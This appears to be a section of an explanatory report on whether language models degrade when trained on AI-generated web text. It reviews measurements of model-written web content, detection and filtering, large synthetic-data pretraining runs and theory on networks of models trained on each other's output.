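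## Does the argument hold for today's language models?

Most of the damage in the experiments so far occurred in small models, in loops that researchers had closed on purpose. Companies that build large language models train on a much messier mixture, and the worry about their models needs four premises:

1. Model output is displacing human data.
2. Developers cannot keep the two apart, or don't.
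3. Training as developers now practise it is not stable enough to tolerate the mixture.
4. Nothing else supplies the information that human data would have supplied.

If all four premises are true, later models will lose accuracy or variety. The argument fails if any premise is false, but the same premise can be false for English news and true for Inuktitut.

### How much of the web models have written

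Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They ran all 490,000 pages through Open Pangram, a program that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed signs that a model had written or substantially edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. It varied greatly by type of site:

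| Domain | First half of 2022 | First half of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.7% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The latest .gov figure comes from only about five flagged pages. Since the program flagged about 1% of all pages before ChatGPT existed, university and government sites may still contain almost no model-written text.

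If the program still wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses nothing, the true share for July 2026 is about 9%. The Pew Research Center's methodology also compares Open Pangram with the same company's commercial detector on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but high agreement is expected when most pages are human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If both programs flagged equally many pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5.4% of pages and that only 3.4% were flagged by both. Each program therefore did not flag more than a third of the pages that the other flagged. Such errors can cancel out in an overall percentage, but they still matter to a developer who wants to delete individual pages.

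The figure of 35% is less certain, because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and these are not a random sample. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure using a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and found that models had written or helped to write about 35% of new websites by mid-2025.

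This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies used detectors from the same company, Pangram. Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors before choosing, and Pangram's made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words. But they used only 20 human texts for each range of lengths, and a detector that wrongly flags 14% of human texts would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 20 of them. More reassuringly, the detector found almost no model text on pages from before ChatGPT. Both studies' figures also include pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, so the share of pages without any human writing is smaller.

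Dolezal and colleagues also found that websites with AI text were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other websites were, and much more cheerful. Fact-checkers did not find significantly more false claims in months with more AI text, but with only 33 months to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

Model output also enters data that developers buy as human work. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, cite 2023 work by Veselovsky and colleagues as evidence that it has reached the annotations of paid crowdworkers. If raters ask a chatbot which of two answers is better, the developer gets the model's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, cite an estimate that models generated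 up to 40% of the content on question sites such as Quora.

A growing share of model text does not prove that it is displacing human text. If people keep writing 60 answers a day and models add 40, the model share is 40%. The share is also 40% if people used to write 100 answers a day and now write 60, with models writing the other 40. Human data has been lost only in the second case, and none of these measurements can distinguish the two. The distinction matters because random errors depend on the amount of human data, while recurring errors depend on its share.

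The feedback stability theorem gives a rough idea of how dangerous a given share of model text is. If 65% of new data come from humans, the feedback loop can amplify a calibration error by a factor of at most 1/0.65, or about 1.5, so an error of 2 percentage points could grow to 3.1 points. The model text now on the English-language web would therefore do limited harm by itself, provided that developers' models are nearly calibrated, but tuned chatbots often are not.

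### Can developers keep human text apart?

Developers can still train on older text, from before model output became common. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already have their own copies of the earlier web. Recent text is the difficulty, because a model can learn about the events of 2025 only from text written since then, and model output is most common in that text. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, including data collected up to March 2026.

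Printed books are another source of older text. Sataua (2026) reports in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* that court records showed Anthropic buying millions of books, cutting off their bindings and scanning them for training. Amazon does the same. Reporters for 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* hid a tracking device in a book and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees scan books and destroy them in the process.

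It is less clear that companies buy books to avoid model output. The best-known evidence, reported in 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*, is a sales pitch in which ISBNdb, a book database company, advertised old books as free of AI text. ISBNdb later removed the offer, called it a "test of market interest" and denied ever buying or scanning a book for AI training, according to 404 Media. Sataua also describes an email in which a firm called 2077AI asked a Dutch bookseller for 3,001 titles, mostly published in 2020 and 2021. Those dates would suit a buyer who wanted text from just before ChatGPT, but the firm gave no reason in the email. Well-edited books are valuable training data anyway. At 100,000 tokens each, a million books would supply under 1% of a corpus the size of Motif 3's.

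Developers need a detector to filter model output from recent web pages, and even a mediocre one helps. Suppose 35% of new pages are model output and the detector wrongly removes 1% of human-written pages. About 5% of the remaining pages are synthetic if it catches 90% of the model output, and about 17% if it catches only 63%.

In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose scoring whole collections of text instead of single pages, so that errors on individual documents average out. They measure three properties: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much several small language models disagree about the text's probability. The score is the collection's statistical distance from a sample of text that predates chatbots. Developers can use the score without knowing which model produced the synthetic text.

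The tests of this method are tiny, and they mostly show how hard the problem is. Vocabulary alone ranked 36 test collections by their share of synthetic text more accurately (rank correlation 0.97) than the combined score did (0.93). But the synthetic text was six repetitive sentences that the researchers wrote by hand, and a good chatbot would not repeat itself so obviously. With a naive threshold, the method also flagged 21% of clean encyclopaedic, legal and clinical collections, instead of the intended 5%. A threshold from a separate calibration sample reduced this to about 4%.

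Myakala and colleagues then mixed eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% synthetic, removed the most suspicious parts and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. Removing up to 60% made no difference, since the model had learned the facts anyway. Removing 75% deleted some of the facts, and recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version and from 88% to 63% in the other. A filter that is too strict can therefore cause the loss of rare content it is supposed to prevent.

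Developers can track synthetic data much more easily when they generated it themselves. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for example, divides its model's training corpus into natural, semi-synthetic and fully synthetic data. The semi-synthetic part includes augmented web pages and corrected solutions to existing problems. But some of the "natural" web pages may contain model-generated text from elsewhere.

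Outsiders often can't check any of this. California now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic list synthetic data as a category without identifying specific datasets. The second premise is false for old text and for a developer's own synthetic data, and only partly true for new web pages.

### The case that the alarming experiments are unrealistic

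Schaeffer and colleagues reject the replace regime as unrealistic. They list five conditions that they think large-scale pretraining meets: compute grows, datasets grow, data quality improves, synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, and the proportion of real data falls. Under these conditions, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average loss. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but leave open how many and how fast.

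The results on accumulation support this forecast for average loss, but Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about timescales is much less reassuring than it sounds. When a table of probabilities is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, the expected number of rounds until one entry holds all the probability is proportional to the number of examples times the entropy of the original distribution. Assuming about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

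Rare content disappears far sooner in the same model. A phrase that occurs once in its dataset has the same 37% chance of disappearing in one round as "piano" had. The chance rises to 53% within two rounds and 84% within ten, regardless of the dataset's size. Even a phrase that occurs ten times has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. A dataset of a quadrillion tokens would therefore preserve common words for an extremely long time, but a fact that only one person wrote down is safe only if the original page stays in the training data.

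The argument is also weaker if model output grows quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some guarantees for accumulating data require the rate of AI data generation not to grow too fast. Suppose every fit has the same recurring error $b$ and developers add no new human data. If they add equal batches of model output, the tenth model is off by $2.9b$. If each batch is as large as everything before it, the tenth model is off by $5.5b$, and the error keeps growing by $0.5b$ per round. If 65% of every batch is human data, however, the error never exceeds about $1.5b$, no matter how fast the dataset grows.

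Their point about quality also needs a qualification. Models write better text than they used to, but better text can still be less typical. Tuned chatbots reproduce proportions less accurately than base models do, and most model text on the web presumably comes from tuned chatbots.

### What happens in large pretraining runs

Researchers at Meta and their colleagues ran the largest controlled test, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). They trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. They compared web pages with three kinds of synthetic text, all written by a version of Mistral 7B: web pages rewritten in clear, encyclopaedic English; web pages rewritten as questions and answers; and new "textbooks" on topics taken from the web. In the main experiments, synthetic text made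 up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the training data. They measured the models' loss on Wikipedia and 14 other collections of English text.

| Training data | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| One third rewritten pages | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, for large budgets |
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |
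| Textbooks only | Much worse |

In a finer search, the best share of rewritten pages was around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Text generated by a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion, and for the encyclopaedic rewriting it was worse.

These results contradict the idea that any synthetic data must make a model worse. Dohmatob and colleagues had derived their result by comparing synthetic data with human data that followed exactly the rule on which they tested the model. The web pages in this experiment were unfiltered and differed from the test collections. Suppose training on web pages alone puts some estimate off by $+1$, and training on synthetic text alone puts it off by $-2$. The synthetic text is twice as bad, yet a mixture with one third of it is exactly right,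 because

$$\tfrac23\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot(-2)=0.$$

Real errors won't cancel so neatly, but the example shows how a mixture can beat both of its ingredients.

Using unfiltered pages also makes the synthetic text look better. Kang and colleagues compare the rewriting to an aggressive quality filter. A developer who already removes spam and broken pages would gain less from rewriting, and the experiment did not measure how much less.

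Extrapolating from the sizes they tested, they predict that models trained only on rewritten text will fall behind models trained on web pages as the number of parameters grows. They also find that the advantage of making textbooks one third of the training data shrinks as models grow. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes a similar pattern, in which mathematical and instruction-style data help small models quickly but then reach a limit, while web text becomes more useful as models grow. Ordinary human writing seems to matter more for the largest models, perhaps because they have enough capacity to learn its rare details.

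The Meta study covered only one round, so it tests whether synthetic data are useful, not whether repeated training on model output is stable. A model could also get worse on rare subjects without much change in its average loss.

Developers have since used far more synthetic data than this. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a 20-trillion-token mix, and about 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens came from rephrasing web text. *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and the project's smaller models trained on 22 trillion tokens. The Trinity data build on the rephrasing method in *BeyondWeb* (2025), which notes that several other organisations have spent heavily on rephrased corpora.

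If 40% of a training mix were synthetic and the rest came from web pages, 10% of them written by models, the mix would be 54% human. Web contamination alone would bring in far less synthetic data. Developers added most of it on purpose, evidently because they think it helps, and small models can benefit a lot. *It's All Training* reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on the synthetic corpus SYNTH could answer questions immediately. The same model trained on web data gave no valid answers without further training, and even with that training it trailed by more than ten points.

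Rephrasing also keeps this text closer to human writing than the loops in most experiments did. If every generation of models rewrites the original pages, each new page is only one rewrite away from a human text, even after many generations. A model trained on earlier rewrites can still pass on its style, but its input contains the original facts. When each generation rewrites the previous generation's output instead, the number of rewrites separating a page from its human source grows, as it does under the replace regime.

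So the third premise is false for one round of training on a well-chosen mixture, and probably false for average loss over several rounds. No experiment at this scale has tested whether it holds for rare content over many rounds.

### What could stand in for human data

Developers also get human data from sources other than web pages. Goodwin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose using data from users, who can opt out, and from human evaluators. When a programmer takes an error message to a chatbot instead of a forum, the chatbot's developer may receive her question and perhaps a follow-up that shows whether the answer worked, but other developers receive neither.

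In mathematics and programming, a verifier can supply information that the model lacks. But the largest synthetic corpora do not rely mainly on verification. *K2-Horizon* states that most of its synthetic pretraining data is unverified: its developers did not compare mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. They argue that strict filtering would discard this text and reduce diversity.

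They instead tie the text to human sources by retrieving related pages from an index of 994 million web documents before generating each document. To check for variety, they compressed the results, since repetitive text compresses better, and found that their final corpora compressed much like natural web text and code. This is a sensible test for repetition and takes little compute, but it could miss a change of subject. If every article on beekeeping were replaced by a different article on gardening, the corpus might compress just as well.

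The other substitutes are weaker because people choosing among outputs favour what is already popular, a model's confidence adds no new facts, and a content filter can let a hidden trait through. The fourth premise is therefore false where a program can check the answer, but mostly true for local knowledge, new events and the variety of human writing, where synthetic data still depend on human documents.

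### Many models that learn from one another

The web contains output from many companies' models, so each model learns partly from the others. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. Human data sources and models that their developers no longer update have no incoming arrows, and they count as stable sources because they don't change.

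A model is cut off if no chain of arrows leads to it from any stable source. Collapse here means that a model's error, divided by the error it would have with the same amount of human data, grows without limit over the rounds. Wu and colleagues prove that a model collapses if and only if it is cut off or a chain of arrows leads to it from a cut-off model.

In one of their examples, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on human data and the output of one of the three. The three collapse because they receive no outside data, and the fourth collapses with them, even if 99% of its data are human. In another example, adding one link makes a whole network collapse. Four models learn, directly or through others, from a fixed model, and none of them collapses. When the fixed model starts to learn only from one of the four, all five collapse, although one of them still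 has its own human data.

Collapse in the theorem's sense can have a small effect. Suppose model A estimates the mean of a bell curve of width 1, using 100 of its own samples per round. After 100 rounds, its typical error is 1. If model B takes half of its data from A and the rest from people, it inherits an error of 0.5. With 10% from A the error is 0.1, and with 1% it is 0.01. The error keeps growing in all three cases, so B meets the theorem's definition of collapse, but at 1% a developer would hardly notice the error for a very long time.

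The theorem also assumes that every source supplies at least a fixed fraction of a model's data and that training sets grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If the human share of the data shrank toward zero, the theorem would no longer apply.

Real networks of models look fairly safe by this standard. According to the 2026 technical reports, those models were trained on human text or on text derived from it, so none of them is cut off from human data. The danger would come from a group of models that learned only from each other and then published a lot of text.

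Models can also gain from each other. Vu and colleagues gave two copies of a Llama model with about a billion parameters the same set of books. Each copy also had private data, which was science questions for one and school mathematics for the other. Over 15 rounds, they retrained both models on the original data, on the two models' pooled output, or on equal parts of each. The table gives the loss on each task and the similarity of the two models' answers, where 1 means identical in meaning.

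| | At the start | No synthetic data | 50% synthetic | 100% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model, science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model, mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model, mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model, science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity on science prompts | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity on mathematics prompts | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

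When half the training data was synthetic, each model stayed about as good at its own task and became much better at the other's. The models had never seen each other's private data, so the synthetic text carried information between them, and that information originally came from humans. The models wrote the text in response to prompts from their private datasets, so some of the benefit may have come from the human-written prompts themselves.

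The two models also grew more alike. This could gradually eliminate the benefit, because a model can learn from another only what it doesn't already know. It would also weaken the protection that Hodel and West found in groups of different models.

Developers already draw on many of the same sources. *Motif 3* reports that about 70% of its model's training data comes from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection. A.X K2 also uses Nemotron's English web text and code, along with synthetic data from stronger open models, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). If such a collection leaves out a dialect or a small forum, all models trained mainly on it will have the same gap, and they cannot fill it by training on each other's output.
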